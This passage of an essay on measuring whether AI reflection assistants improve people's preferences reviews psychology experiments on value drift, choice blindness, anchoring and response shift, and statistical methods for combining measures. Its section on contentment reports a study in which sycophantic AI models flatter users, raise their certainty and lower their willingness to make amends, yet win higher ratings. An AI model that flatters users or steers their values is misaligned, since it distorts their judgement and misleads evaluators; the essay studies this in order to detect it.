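Even a complete set of correlations between the five families wouldn't explain why the scores rise together. Ruth's scores could improve because her conversation left her with a better preference, or because it left her more certain, more pleased or talked into something. Some experiments help to separate these possibilities because researchers changed people's answers with a card trick, a falsified questionnaire or a random number, none of which makes a preference better. If a measure would have improved in such an experiment, a rise in it can't show on its own that a reflection assistant has helped.

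### Values that drift towards the choice

A congruence score improves if the person's stated values move towards the choice. Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, tested whether this happens. First, 80 students rated how desirable various job features were and how much weight they gave to salary, holiday, office and commute. After an unrelated task, they read job offers from two imaginary department stores. Splendor offered a private office and an 18-minute commute, but paid $600 below the industry average of $40,000 and gave little holiday. Bonnie's Best paid $800 above the average and gave more holiday, but offered a cubicle and a 40-minute commute. Half the students read that Splendor was in a fun part of town and Bonnie's Best in a dull industrial one, and the other half read the reverse. All the students then chose a job and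 rated the features again.

Most students chose the job with the good location, 92% of them when it was Splendor and 72% when it was Bonnie's Best. A lively neighbourhood doesn't make a private office more pleasant, yet the students' ratings of the other features moved to favour the job they had chosen. The weights they gave to office, commute and holiday moved the same way, but the weight they gave to salary didn't. Internal consistency also improved, with Cronbach's alpha for the ratings and the choice rising from −0.22 to 0.48. A researcher who saw only the second set of ratings would have found coherent values that matched the choice.

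In a second experiment, Simon and colleagues removed the location and told another 80 students to hold off deciding, because a third company might buy one of the stores. Students who went on to choose Bonnie's Best had already shifted their ratings towards it before anyone asked them for a preference. The ratings of students who chose Splendor changed little until their final decision. So researchers can't rule out the drift by asking about values just before people choose.

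*Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) explains a statistical objection to this kind of study. If a student happens to rate the cubicle a little too low the first time, her choice and her second rating are both likely to be closer to what she really thinks. Her ratings will then seem to move towards her choice even though she hasn't changed her mind. Chen and Risen showed the problem by having people rate paintings twice before choosing between two of them. The second ratings still moved in favour of the painting each person later chose.

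A careless first rating is unlikely to explain all of the drift. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2008), 28 students rated the features a third time, a week later, after being told that both stores had moved out of state. Their average lean towards the chosen job was 0.41 before the offers, 0.95 at the decision and 0.10 a week later. If carelessness were the only problem, the third rating should have leaned as far as the second. In another experiment, with 82 students and two pairs of jobs, the lean faded within about 15 minutes in three of the four groups.

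Simon and colleagues conclude that the shifts don't last, but one of their results doesn't fit. On a scale from 0 to 8, the average weight that students gave to the drawbacks of their chosen job fell from 5.7 to 4.57 at the decision and was still only 4.75 a week later. With 28 students, this may be chance. But a congruence score depends on the weights as much as on the ratings, so a lasting shift in either could affect the score.

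A researcher can therefore look for drift by asking Ruth again some weeks later how much her evenings and her pay matter to her, in a questionnaire that doesn't mention either employer. This test is weaker for her than for the students, because their offers had disappeared and she will be working in one of the two jobs. Simon and colleagues expect shifts to last longer when people keep returning to a decision or when its features are new to them.

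Drift also affects some scores more than others. The students' choices mostly agreed with their first ratings, and the drift widened the gap between the jobs without reversing it. It is therefore a problem for a score that uses the size of the gap, but less so for one that records only which job comes out ahead, unless the two jobs are close. Ruth's weight for evenings rose from 4 to 8 on a ten-point scale, a much bigger change than any average shift in these experiments. Drift alone probably wouldn't produce it, but drift combined with an assistant's leading questions might.

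### Planted preferences that last

A retest shows whether a preference lasts, but not where it came from. Johansson and colleagues showed 40 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Only a third of the swaps were detected, even counting people who mentioned something odd at the end. This failure to notice is called choice blindness.

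Later in the same session, the participants chose again from the same pairs, this time with no swaps. They picked the same face as before in 93.3% of the unswapped pairs, but in only 56.6% of the swapped ones. When they hadn't noticed the swap, they did so in 43.8% of pairs, so in most of these pairs they now preferred the face they had first turned down. Chen and Risen's objection doesn't apply here, because the experimenter decided which choices to reverse.

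Preferences between strangers' faces are probably easy to change, and a study that Johansson's colleagues later cited found no effect on them after a week. Political opinions should be harder to change. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues asked 140 people in Lund, Sweden, how far they agreed with 12 proposals, such as returning schools to national control. The experimenter then went through four of the answers with each person on a tablet, after the software had secretly moved two of the four to the opposite side of the scale. People could correct any answer they thought was wrong, but they accepted about half of the altered ones as their own.

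Participants answered the same questions on paper a few minutes later and again after about a week. Where they had accepted an altered answer, their new answer was on the opposite side of the scale from their original opinion 73% of the time after a few minutes and 41% of the time after a week. For answers the software had not altered, the figure after a week was 12%. When Strandberg and colleagues repeated the experiment with 232 people, the figures were 67%, 47% and 17%.

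These people had heard no new fact or argument. If a researcher had first measured their opinions after the tablet session and then again a week later, many of the planted opinions would have counted as stable. A measurement before the session would have shown that their opinions had changed, but not whether they had improved. The researcher could then explain to people what had influenced them and ask whether they still held the new view. Ruth, for example, could be told in a note that the assistant had asked about her evenings six times and her pay once. If she still had the same preference after reading it, that preference would be less likely to depend on the assistant's emphasis.

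Consistency between related answers isn't a safeguard either. In a 2003 experiment by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, business students wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price in dollars. They said whether they would buy each of several products at that price, then named the most they would pay. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of about $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered about $16. But nearly all of them offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better of two wines. Their offers were in a sensible order even though a random number had set the level, a pattern the researchers called coherent arbitrariness.

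Offers like these would pass a scope test, because people would still pay more for more of a good thing. To detect the anchor's effect, a researcher has to vary the anchor, just as they would vary whether a reflection assistant brings up pay or free evenings first.

### Good arguments for a view nobody held

Reasoning quality seems harder to confuse with certainty, contentment or persuasion, because the person has to give reasons. But people can give good reasons for an opinion that isn't theirs. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) used a trick paper questionnaire to reverse people's answers to moral questions, including current controversies. Of the participants, 69% missed at least one of two reversals, and many of them then argued coherently and without hesitation for the opposite of what they had just written.

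Someone scoring these arguments would find relevant, clearly stated reasons. The scorer probably couldn't identify the false ones from their style, since Strandberg and colleagues report that earlier studies found no differences in meaning or emotion between people's explanations of real and swapped choices.

Giving reasons also strengthened the planted opinions. Strandberg and colleagues had half their participants only confirm each answer on the tablet, while the other half also explained it. With both experiments pooled, people who accepted an altered answer moved towards it within minutes, by about 20 points on a 100-point scale if they had only confirmed it and about 30 if they had also explained it. The length of the explanation made no detectable difference, so arguing for the view at all seems to have been enough.

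This matters for reflection assistants, which mostly ask people to explain themselves. If an assistant misreads Ruth early on and asks why evenings are so important to her, she may find reasons and then believe them. But being asked to explain can help people catch an error. In the two experiments, participants who had to explain their answers corrected 53% and 56% of the alterations, against 44% and 46% for those who only confirmed them. The difference wasn't statistically significant once the researchers controlled for how strong and confident the original opinions were. People who scored higher on a short test of analytical thinking also corrected more alterations.

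To tell whether Ruth's reasons are her own, someone other than the assistant could ask for them before the conversation and compare them with the reasons she gives afterward. She may have discovered a new reason by talking, so a mismatch would justify more questions but wouldn't prove a problem. Researchers could also ask whether she would take a third job that is close to home and well paid but keeps her at work until eight most nights. If she would, her stated concern for her evenings wasn't guiding her choices. Turning it down would show only that the concern guides her now, which could be true even if the assistant gave it to her.

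### Contentment without a better choice

People grow fonder of choices they can't reverse. In a 2002 study by Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert, photography students made two prints of their own pictures and could keep only one. Some had to decide for good, and others had several days to swap. The students who couldn't swap ended up liking their prints more. Other students, asked to predict how they would feel, didn't expect this difference.

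The researchers decided who could swap, so the students who had to keep their prints hadn't chosen better ones. A careers service could lower its clients' regret in the same way, by pressing them to sign a contract the same afternoon. Regret scores are therefore comparable only between people who are equally free to change their minds. If the transport authority gives Ruth a trial month and the consultancy doesn't, she may be less content at the authority, even if that's the job she should want.

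Wellbeing has a similar weakness, because people adapt to circumstances they would never have chosen. If Ruth's mood is good a year into the job, she may have wanted the right thing, or she may have settled in as she would have at the consultancy. It would be better to compare her with people who wanted the same job but ended up in the other one by chance, for example because of a hiring freeze.

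An assistant can also make people content by agreeing with them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that the 11 AI models they tested affirmed what users had done 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts. In three experiments with 2,405 people, even one conversation with a sycophantic AI, meaning one that agrees with users or flatters them too much, made participants less willing to take responsibility.

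Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title describes two experiments in more detail. In one, 804 people imagined being the narrator of a conflict in which an online community had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. They read an AI response that either took the narrator's side or agreed with the community. Those who read the supportive response rated their behaviour about two points more right on a seven-point scale. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

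In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. An evaluator who relied on certainty, satisfaction and trust would have found that all three favored the sycophantic model, and would have recommended it.

The evidence that users' judgment got worse is stronger in the first experiment, where each conflict had an outside verdict, though it came from strangers on the internet. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who was right, so some of the people who left more convinced may have had good reason. The comparison was also between two AI models, so it doesn't show how much the sycophantic one raised people's confidence and how much the other lowered it. But it does show that people's certainty depends on how much the assistant agrees with them.

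One way to check for flattery is to compare people who start with opposite leanings. Suppose two groups of job-seekers give the same weights to pay and evenings, but one leans towards the consultancy and the other towards the transport authority. If both groups become equally more confident in the job they already favoured, the assistant has probably just agreed with them. To test for persuasion, a study could add a comparison group whose assistant deliberately pushes one option. Transcripts may also show signs of flattery. In Cheng and colleagues' exploratory analysis, the sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view. An assistant that agreed with Ruth might likewise never raise the best points in favour of the job she was rejecting.

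### When being unsure is correct

People who feel uncertain score worse on the Decisional Conflict Scale, which can encourage what Kaltoft and colleagues call "false clarity" bias, where a decision aid makes a close choice look clear. Respondents report whether they feel sure, and also rate the statements "This decision is easy for me to make" and "I am clear about what choice is best for me". Someone who correctly sees that two options are about equally good for them should disagree with at least the second statement.

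Suppose a patient understands her options and feels supported, so she agrees with the other 13 statements, but she strongly disagrees with these three because her two treatments really are that close. She scores 39, which is in the range O'Connor associates with delay. A second patient, whose doctor has left out the main drawback of one treatment, agrees with all 16 statements and scores 25, which counts as a better state of mind on this scale.

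In the 20 trials that Kaltoft and colleagues examined, patients who used a decision aid had uncertainty scores that averaged 46% higher than the mean of the scale's other four parts, compared with 22% higher among patients with usual care. The uncertainty statements therefore made the aids look less effective than the rest of the scale did, though the aids still lowered the total score by about 8 points out of 100 in those trials. The problem is worse in a four-question version of the scale, where a single question about feeling sure makes up a quarter of the score.

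Misra-Hebert and Kattan replied that conflict should end in certainty, whether through a clear recommendation from the doctor or the patient's own careful thought. They have a point, because someone who agonises for a year over two equally good jobs isn't better off for noticing that they are equal. But people can end their conflict without becoming certain that one option is best. Ruth could decide that both jobs would suit her, toss a coin and accept one. She would be ready to act, and right not to think she had found the better job.

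The scale doesn't separate being ready to choose from believing that one option is better, so a researcher would have to ask about each separately. If conflict is a stage that people should pass through, they may still be in the middle of it at the end of a forty-minute conversation, and a higher score then could be a good sign.

Experimenters can test a certainty measure by giving participants a payoff card, as in the induced-value experiments described earlier. On the earlier card, a job with 20 evenings at home and a £60,000 salary earned participants £10, and one with 25 evenings and £50,000 would earn them the same. Participants who say these jobs are equally good are right, so a sound measure shouldn't give them a worse score than participants who are sure that one is better. When one job is worth £10 and the other £6, participants who are sure that the first is better should get a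 better score than those who are unsure.

Regret and uncertainty also differ ethically from the rest of the scale. Feeling informed and knowing one's values help people decide for themselves, so a clinician has a reason to encourage both even if the choice stays the same. Feeling certain and having no regrets are comforts, which have some value. But a clinician can provide them by never mentioning the alternative, and this would take part of the decision away from the patient.

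### When the scale changes its meaning

All these tests assume that a score of 7 means the same thing before and after the conversation. It may not, because an assistant that changes how people think about a decision can also change how they read the questions. Health researchers call this response shift.

Before her conversation, Ruth gives herself 7 out of 10 for the statement "I am clear about what matters most to me". Afterwards she gives herself 7 again, but now thinks she deserved only a 4 the first time, because she hadn't noticed how much her evenings mattered. Her standard for being clear has risen along with her clarity, so comparing the two scores hides an improvement. Scores could also rise without any improvement if the assistant taught people that being clear just means naming one top priority. A conversation can also change which parts of a question people give most weight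 to, or what they take a word like "clear" to mean.

Researchers can detect some of these shifts with a test of measurement invariance, which checks whether the questions relate to the attribute in the same way on both occasions. It uses the common-cause model with one extra term:

answer = intercept + loading × attribute + error

The intercept is the expected answer from someone whose attribute is at zero, so it shows how easy the statement is to agree with. The researcher fits the model jointly to people's answers from before and after the conversation, first letting the loadings differ between the two occasions and then forcing them to be equal. If the model now fits clearly worse, at least one question relates differently to the attribute than it did before, which suggests a change of meaning. If it fits about as well, the researcher also forces the intercepts to be equal. A worse fit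 at this stage suggests that people have changed the standard by which they judge themselves.

To illustrate what the second stage detects, suppose hundreds of job-seekers answer four questions about clarity on a scale from 0 to 10, and their average clarity truly rises by one point.

| Statement | Loading | Average before | Expected after | Observed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could explain my choice to a friend | 1.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
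| I know what I would be giving up | 0.8 | 5.5 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| I can picture my life in each job | 0.9 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| I am clear about what matters most to me | 0.9 | 7.0 | 7.9 | 6.8 |

The first three averages fit a one-point rise in clarity, but the last is 1.1 points below what that rise predicts. Its intercept has dropped, as it would if people had started to judge themselves more strictly on that question. Averaging the four questions would show a rise of about 0.6, instead of 0.9 without the shift. The usual remedy is to let that intercept differ and base the comparison on the other three questions.

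The test has a serious weakness because it detects only uneven shifts. If a flattering assistant made people rate themselves more generously on every question, by 1.0, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 points, the averages would rise as they would if people had become clearer, and the test would not detect the problem. It also needs a large sample and answers that share a common cause. An index such as the one Dowie and Kaltoft defend has no loadings to compare, although the weights people give to its parts may shift in much the same way.

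Other methods cover part of the gap. Researchers can ask people after the conversation to rate how clear they were before it, as Ruth did when she gave her earlier self a 4. However, people may misremember, or may want to believe that the conversation helped. Researchers can get a better check by having everyone rate the same fictional person before and after the conversation. Suppose this person, Sam, can list the salary and hours of two jobs but can't say why he wants either. If people give Sam 6 for clarity before the conversation and 4 after it, their standard has risen, because Sam hasn't changed.

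### Lookalikes and how to test for them

For each measure, the table lists something other than a better preference that could improve the score, and a test that would help tell the two apart.

| Measure | What can improve it without a better preference | Distinguishing test |
|---|---|---|
| Values-choice congruence | Stated values drift towards the favoured option | Ask about values before people see the options, and again weeks later without naming them |
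| Stability | A planted opinion or an arbitrary starting point | Measure before the conversation too, vary the opening question at random, and tell people what influenced them |
| Regret | People can't reverse the choice, so they make their peace with it | Compare only people who are equally free to switch |
| Reasoning quality | People argue well for a view that someone gave them | Collect reasons beforehand, and see whether the later reasons predict choices in a new case |
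| Experienced wellbeing | People adapt to whatever they end up with | Compare with people who wanted the same option but got the other by accident |
| Low decisional conflict | False clarity about a close call | Include near-ties, where being unsure is correct |
| Satisfaction with the assistant, and trust in it | The assistant agrees with the user | See whether people with the same values but opposite leanings both become surer |
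| Any questionnaire given before and after | Response shift | Test measurement invariance, and have people rate the same fictional person both times |

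## When does agreement between several measures count as evidence?

All five measures can improve without a better preference, but for different reasons. Ruth's stated values may drift towards the job she favours, which would raise her congruence score, and a kind manager may raise her mood score. Drift in her values wouldn't make her manager kind, so if both scores rise, a better preference starts to look like a simpler explanation than two separate causes.

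This reasoning is called triangulation. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, define it as combining results from several approaches whose main biases differ and are largely unrelated. Repeating the same study is not enough, because a biased method can give the same wrong answer every time. EASE's *B* (2018), a science editors' summary of an article by Marcus Munafò and George Davey Smith, makes the same point and adds that each approach needs its own unrelated assumptions.

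Lawlor and colleagues compare three ways of estimating how much lower blood pressure reduces heart disease. Cohort studies follow people with different blood pressures for years, drug trials lower blood pressure in randomly chosen participants, and genetic studies compare people with and without inherited variants that keep it lower. All three found that lower pressure protects the heart, but the genetic studies found the largest effect and the trials the smallest. The main biases in the cohort studies and the trials would have exaggerated the effect, so those biases can't explain why the two estimates are smaller. The difference is more likely due to time, because the genes had acted for about 55 years on average, while the cohort studies covered about 13 years and the trials under five.

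Researchers who know which way each method errs can learn from disagreement as well as agreement. Triangulation works best when some of the errors are in opposite directions. For example, people who judge themselves more strictly after a conversation will underrate how clear they have become, while coders may overrate people who have picked up impressive vocabulary. If both scores rise, neither mistake explains both increases. But flattery would also raise the self-ratings, so researchers have to rule it out before relying on this comparison.

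### Three measures that are right 70% of the time

Suppose an evaluator has three measures of whether a conversation improved someone's preference. Each gives a yes or a no and is right 70% of the time, whether or not the preference improved. Before seeing any results, the evaluator thinks improvement is as likely as not. After one yes, the probability of improvement is 70%.

If the errors are independent, three yeses are much stronger evidence. The chance of three yeses is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343 when the preference has improved, and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 when it hasn't. So the probability of improvement is:

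0.343 ÷ (0.343 + 0.027) ≈ 93%

If the measures share all their errors, the second and third yes add no evidence, and the probability stays at 70%. Most real cases fall between fully shared and fully independent errors. Suppose a common factor, such as the person's mood, sometimes determines all three answers, and the shared answer is still right 70% of the time. When it doesn't determine them, the three measures err independently.

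| How often a shared cause settles all three answers | Probability of improvement after three yeses |
|---|---|
| Never | 93% |
| One time in five | 84% |
| Half the time | 76% |
| Always | 70% |

If the measures share errors even one time in five, the evaluator loses about 40% of what the extra two measures could have added.

The starting odds also matter. If only one conversation in five improves a preference, three yeses with independent errors raise the probability of improvement to 76%, while three with fully shared errors raise it to 37%.

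Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, state the condition for multiplying in this way. The results must be independent among people whose preferences improved, and also among people whose preferences didn't. This means that within each group, one result doesn't help to predict another. The measures should still correlate across the whole sample if they detect the same thing.

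Different instruments can agree because they share a source of error. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists saw a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome, with both light and electron microscopes. Most scientists now think the structure was an artefact, because the evidence depended on a shared way of preparing the samples. Similarly, a questionnaire and a transcript both depend on what the person believes about their decision at the time.

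Stegenga and Menon also show that two pieces of evidence can each support a hypothesis but count against it when combined. In their example, half the suspects in a murder come from La Jolla. Of those suspects, 60% have blond hair and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% of the other suspects for each trait. Finding either a blond hair or type A blood at the scene therefore raises the chance that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others, so finding both lowers the chance to about 33%. Something similar could happen with preferences. A change in someone's stated values is a mild sign that they reflected, and a close fit between their values and choices is a mild sign that they chose well, but a big change that ends in a perfect fit looks more like drift.

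### Which errors the five families share

The table shows three sources of error that can affect several measures at once, assuming researchers collect each measure in the usual way. Reasoning quality has two rows because a knowledge test and a transcript rating have little in common.

| Measure | Same self-report session | Same mood | Wish to look consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values-choice congruence | Yes | Slightly | Yes |
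| Stability, from a second interview | No | No | Yes |
| Regret | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning quality, from a knowledge test | Yes, but facts decide the score | Slightly | No |
| Reasoning quality, from a transcript | No | Slightly | Yes |
| Experienced wellbeing, at random moments | No | Yes | No |

Congruence and regret scores share the most sources of error, especially if people fill in both forms on the same evening. Someone who tends to tick high numbers will do so on both, and someone who wants the decision to look sensible will report high congruence and low regret. If the researcher asks about regret and wellbeing on the same day, the person's mood can affect both answers. The knowledge test shares the fewest sources of error with the other measures, since wanting to look consistent doesn't help someone remember a fact such as a salary.

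Some of the shared error is avoidable. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* recommends choosing complementary approaches in advance and varying the method, the people or the measurement. A researcher could take the values ratings before the conversation, send the regret scale months later and ask a friend of Ruth's about her mood. But calculating congruence in two ways from the same ratings wouldn't help. Lawlor and colleagues don't count several analyses of one dataset as triangulation, because any flaw in the data affects them all.

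Spacing out the questionnaires doesn't remove an error that comes from the assistant. If the assistant talks Ruth into the transport job, it changes her values, her choice and her reasons together. Congruence, stability and the transcript rating may then all improve, even if a different researcher collects each one in a different month. The strength of the evidence from their agreement therefore depends on the rival explanation. The three measures count as nearly three independent pieces of evidence against the suspicion that Ruth was in a good mood, but as not much more than one against the suspicion that the assistant persuaded her.

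### Estimating accuracy without a right answer

The 70% in these calculations was an assumption. Nobody knows how often a measure of preference quality is right, because there is no ground truth to check it against. Medical researchers have the same problem when no perfect test exists for a disease. One solution is latent class analysis, which estimates the accuracy of several imperfect tests from the pattern of their results. Hui and Walter published a version for diagnostic tests in 1980.

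The method assumes that people fall into two hidden groups, such as those whose preferences improved and those whose preferences didn't, and that the tests err independently within each group. With three yes-or-no tests, the unknowns are:

- the share of people in the improved group (1)
- each test's chance of a yes in the improved group (3)
- each test's chance of a yes in the other group (3)

With three yes-or-no tests, there are seven unknowns, namely the share of people whose preferences improved and two error rates for each test. The data are the shares of people with each of the eight possible patterns of results, from three yeses to three noes. Because these shares must add up to 100%, only seven are free to vary, which is just enough to find the seven unknowns. Two tests wouldn't be enough, because there would be five unknowns and only three free shares.

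Suppose 1,000 people take three tests, and 185 get three yeses, 185 get three noes, and each of the six mixed patterns has 105 people. Any two of the tests agree for 580 people, or 58%. To keep the algebra short, assume that half the people improved and that every test has the same accuracy, *a*, in both groups. Two tests agree when both are right or both are wrong, so:

*a*² + (1 − *a*)² = 0.58

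The solution is *a* = 0.7, assuming that the tests are better than guessing. Without that assumption, *a* could also be 0.3, with the two groups swapped. The researcher can estimate *a* this way without knowing whose preference really improved.

Now suppose that none of the tests detects preference quality. Half the people are in a good mood, which is unrelated to their preferences, and each test identifies a person's mood correctly 70% of the time. The counts are the same as before, with 185 people in each of the two patterns where all the tests agree and 105 in each mixed pattern. Latent class analysis again estimates that the tests are 70% accurate, but this is their accuracy at detecting mood. As measures of preference quality, they are no better than tossing a coin, and nobody could tell this from the data.

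Partly shared errors are also misleading, and they are harder to spot. If a shared cause determines all three answers one time in five, as in the table above, the tests agree with each other about 66% of the time. The analysis then estimates their accuracy at 79% when it is really 70%, so the evaluator would overrate each measure and give too much weight to their agreement.

A researcher can try to estimate shared errors by adding terms for them. With three tests, letting one pair share errors by a different amount in each group raises the number of unknowns from seven to nine, but there are still only seven free proportions. A fourth test helps because, without terms for shared errors, four tests give 15 free proportions for nine unknowns, and the six spare proportions can be used to check whether the model fits. But four tests form six pairs, and a separate term for each pair in each group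 would add 12 unknowns, so the researcher still has to decide from outside knowledge which pairs probably share errors.

Another option is to give two tests to two groups with different rates of improvement, such as people who used the assistant and people who didn't. This leaves six unknowns: the rate of improvement in each group and, for each test, the chance of a yes from someone who has improved and from someone who hasn't. The results supply six independent proportions, three from each group. The method works only if each test is equally accurate in both groups. A flattering assistant would break that condition, because its users would be more likely to give favourable answers whether or not their preferences had improved.

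The method also requires a common cause, so it doesn't help anyone who regards preference quality as an index. It sorts people into improved and not improved, though improvement is probably a matter of degree.

### Reflection and the wrong poster

*Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) describes an experiment in which reflection seemed to make preferences worse. The researchers showed 43 women at the University of Virginia two art posters (a Monet and a Van Gogh) and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Half the women, chosen at random, wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their degree and career plans. All of them rated the posters, and then each chose one to take home while nobody was watching. Of the women who hadn't analysed their reasons,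 95% took an art poster, compared with 64% of those who had.

About 25 days later, a different experimenter phoned the women to ask whether they still had the poster, had hung it up, planned to keep it and liked it, and how much they would sell it for. On a combined scale where 0 was about average, the women who had analysed their reasons scored −0.26 and the others 0.26.

Wilson and colleagues think that people find it easier to say what is good about a funny cat poster than about a Monet. The women in their study gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them. The women then adopted the opinion their reasons implied, but their usual taste came back once they had forgotten the reasons.

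On the day itself, the women who had analysed their reasons liked the poster they chose at least as much as the other group liked theirs. Their choices matched their ratings about as well as the other group's did, and the average correlation between their ratings and their reasons was 0.93. A researcher who had measured satisfaction, congruence and reasons that afternoon would have found that the three measures agreed and gave no sign of a problem, but all three depended on the reasons the women had just written down.

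Whether reflection harmed the preference depends on whether satisfaction three weeks later is the right test. An earlier paper, *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), used expert opinion instead. Students who analysed why they liked strawberry jams agreed less with experts than students who didn't. Wilson and colleagues admit that this standard is open to question, since there's no harm in liking a jam that experts dislike, so they turned to satisfaction.

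Satisfaction is an imperfect measure because people often come to accept what they can't change. But this wouldn't explain the gap, since both groups were equally free to throw the poster away and participants were assigned at random to analyse their reasons or not. Posters are also mostly for looking at, so living with one for three weeks is a fair test. A defender of the process account could reply that the women who gave reasons had the more considered preference and later lapsed from it. That is hard to believe, because the preference was for a poster of a cat on a rope and they lost interest in it within a month.

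The experiment probably does show harm, but it was small, and Wilson and colleagues' account doesn't explain part of the result. Roughly half of the gap in satisfaction comes from women who analysed their reasons and took an art poster anyway. They were less happy with it than the women in the other group who also took one. That could be chance, or analysing reasons could spoil people's enjoyment in some other way.

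The harm was also concentrated among women who had taken few art courses. They scored −0.54 if they had analysed their reasons and 0.21 if they hadn't, while women who had taken more courses scored −0.02 and 0.14. Wilson and colleagues stress that they aren't criticising reflection in general. Other studies had found that people who focus on their feelings without trying to explain them don't change their attitudes in the same way. Ruth's assistant asked for both kinds of reflection. Asking her to describe an ordinary Tuesday is close to asking her to focus on a feeling, while asking why the salary matters is the kind of question that misled the women with the posters.

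Ruth's satisfaction after three weeks would be a poorer test of her decision, because she may love her free evenings that month but miss the money when she is 70.

### Should methods vote?

Philosophers of science call agreement between different methods robustness, and they disagree about its value when the methods conflict. Stegenga (2009) argues in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* that conflict is the normal case. Results can be inconsistent, as when congruence improves but wellbeing gets worse, or incongruent, meaning that researchers can't compare them without doubtful assumptions. It isn't obvious, for example, how many points of regret are worth a 10% rise in the share of people who keep their choice. Stegenga knows of no principled way to combine such results, and says that robustness is then "worse than useless" because the variety of methods caused the problem.

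His example is how people catch influenza. Clinical experience suggested that it spread through close contact, while mathematical models and some experiments suggested that it could also travel through the air. Officials who had to choose masks for health workers appealed to the "balance of evidence" without explaining how they had weighed it.

Stegenga adds that scientists often calibrate new techniques against old ones, so the two aren't independent. In preference research, for example, if a developer keeps only the questions that correlate with the Decisional Conflict Scale, the new questionnaire will agree with the old one, but the agreement adds very little evidence.

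Heesen, Bright and Zucker (2016), in *Vindicating methodological triangulation*, defend combining methods even when they conflict. They start with how W. E. B. Du Bois estimated the incomes of Black households in Philadelphia in the 1890s. He had four methods, including the family's own estimate and the appearance of the home, but fully trusted none of them, so he placed a household in an income bracket when at least three agreed.

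Heesen and colleagues count each method's answer as a vote and accept the answer with the most votes, choosing at random if there is a tie. Suppose there are three methods and four possible answers. One method is always right and the other two guess at random, but the researcher doesn't know which is which. Voting gives the right answer 9 times in 16, compared with 8 times in 16 for picking one method at random. Heesen and colleagues prove that voting is never worse than a random pick in cases like this, however many methods and answers there are. They agree that if the researcher knows which method is best, she should use that one.

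In *Against methodological gambling*, Trpin argues against the random tie-break. In a similar case with three possible answers, Trpin calculates that voting with the tie-break is right 17 times in 27 and a random pick 15 times in 27. Without the tie-break, voting is also right 15 times in 27. Trpin still recommends withholding judgement when no answer wins, and argues that this is the better policy overall because it avoids some wrong answers.

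The defence depends on the methods erring independently, and Heesen and colleagues leave shared errors to future work. Suppose we ask only whether Ruth's preference improved, and we have one measure that is always right and two that are right half the time, by chance. If the two chance-level measures err independently, a majority vote is right 75% of the time, against 67% for a measure picked at random. But if both follow Ruth's mood, they always agree and outvote the good measure whenever they are wrong. The vote is then right only 50% of the time, which is worse than picking a measure at random.

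Heesen and colleagues suggest a partial remedy: count two methods as one if they almost always give the same result. An evaluator should therefore not count regret, satisfaction and decisional conflict separately if people reported all three on the same form.

Voting also requires every method to measure the same thing, and Stegenga's objection is stronger on this point. Du Bois's methods all estimated a household's income, which had a true value. The five families may be like his methods if preference quality is a single attribute. But if each family captures a different thing that people want from a decision, a vote between them has no correct result.

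### An index, a profile or a veto

Evaluators still have to report something when the measures disagree, and they have three main options. The table gives invented results for two reflection assistants. Each gain is the average change on a 100-point scale compared with people who had no assistant. Regret is reverse-scored, so higher is better for every measure. The last three columns show different sets of weights.

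| Measure | Gain with A | Gain with B | Equal weights | Weights that favour reasoning | Weights that favour wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congruence | 8 | 2 | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Stability | 4 | 3 | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Regret (reversed) | 2 | 6 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Reasoning quality | 9 | 3 | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| Experienced wellbeing | −3 | 5 | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| **Weighted index** | | | A 4.0, B 3.8 | A 6.3, B 3.2 | A 1.5, B 4.6 |

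A weighted index can always rank the assistants because it gives each one a single number, but the ranking depends on the weights. A wins by 3.1 points if reasoning is weighted most heavily, B wins by the same margin if wellbeing is, and they nearly tie with equal weights. Equal weights aren't neutral either, because they count a point of regret the same as a point of congruence. If three of the five scores come from one questionnaire session, equal weights also give that session 60% of the total weight.

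Converting scores to a common unit before combining them doesn't remove the judgement about how to weight them. Wilson and colleagues had to combine whether a woman had hung up her poster with the price she would accept for it. They turned both into standard scores, which measure how far each person is from the average, and gave the three questions about behaviour the same total weight as the two about liking and price. That weighting was reasonable, but it didn't follow from the data.

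A profile lists all five results side by side, and readers decide how to weigh them. A careers service that values sound reasoning and one that values contented clients can use the same study to choose different assistants. But developers can advertise whichever result looks best. If an assistant has no effect, each measure still has about a 1 in 40 chance of showing a statistically significant improvement by luck. With five independent measures, the chance that at least one does is about 12%.

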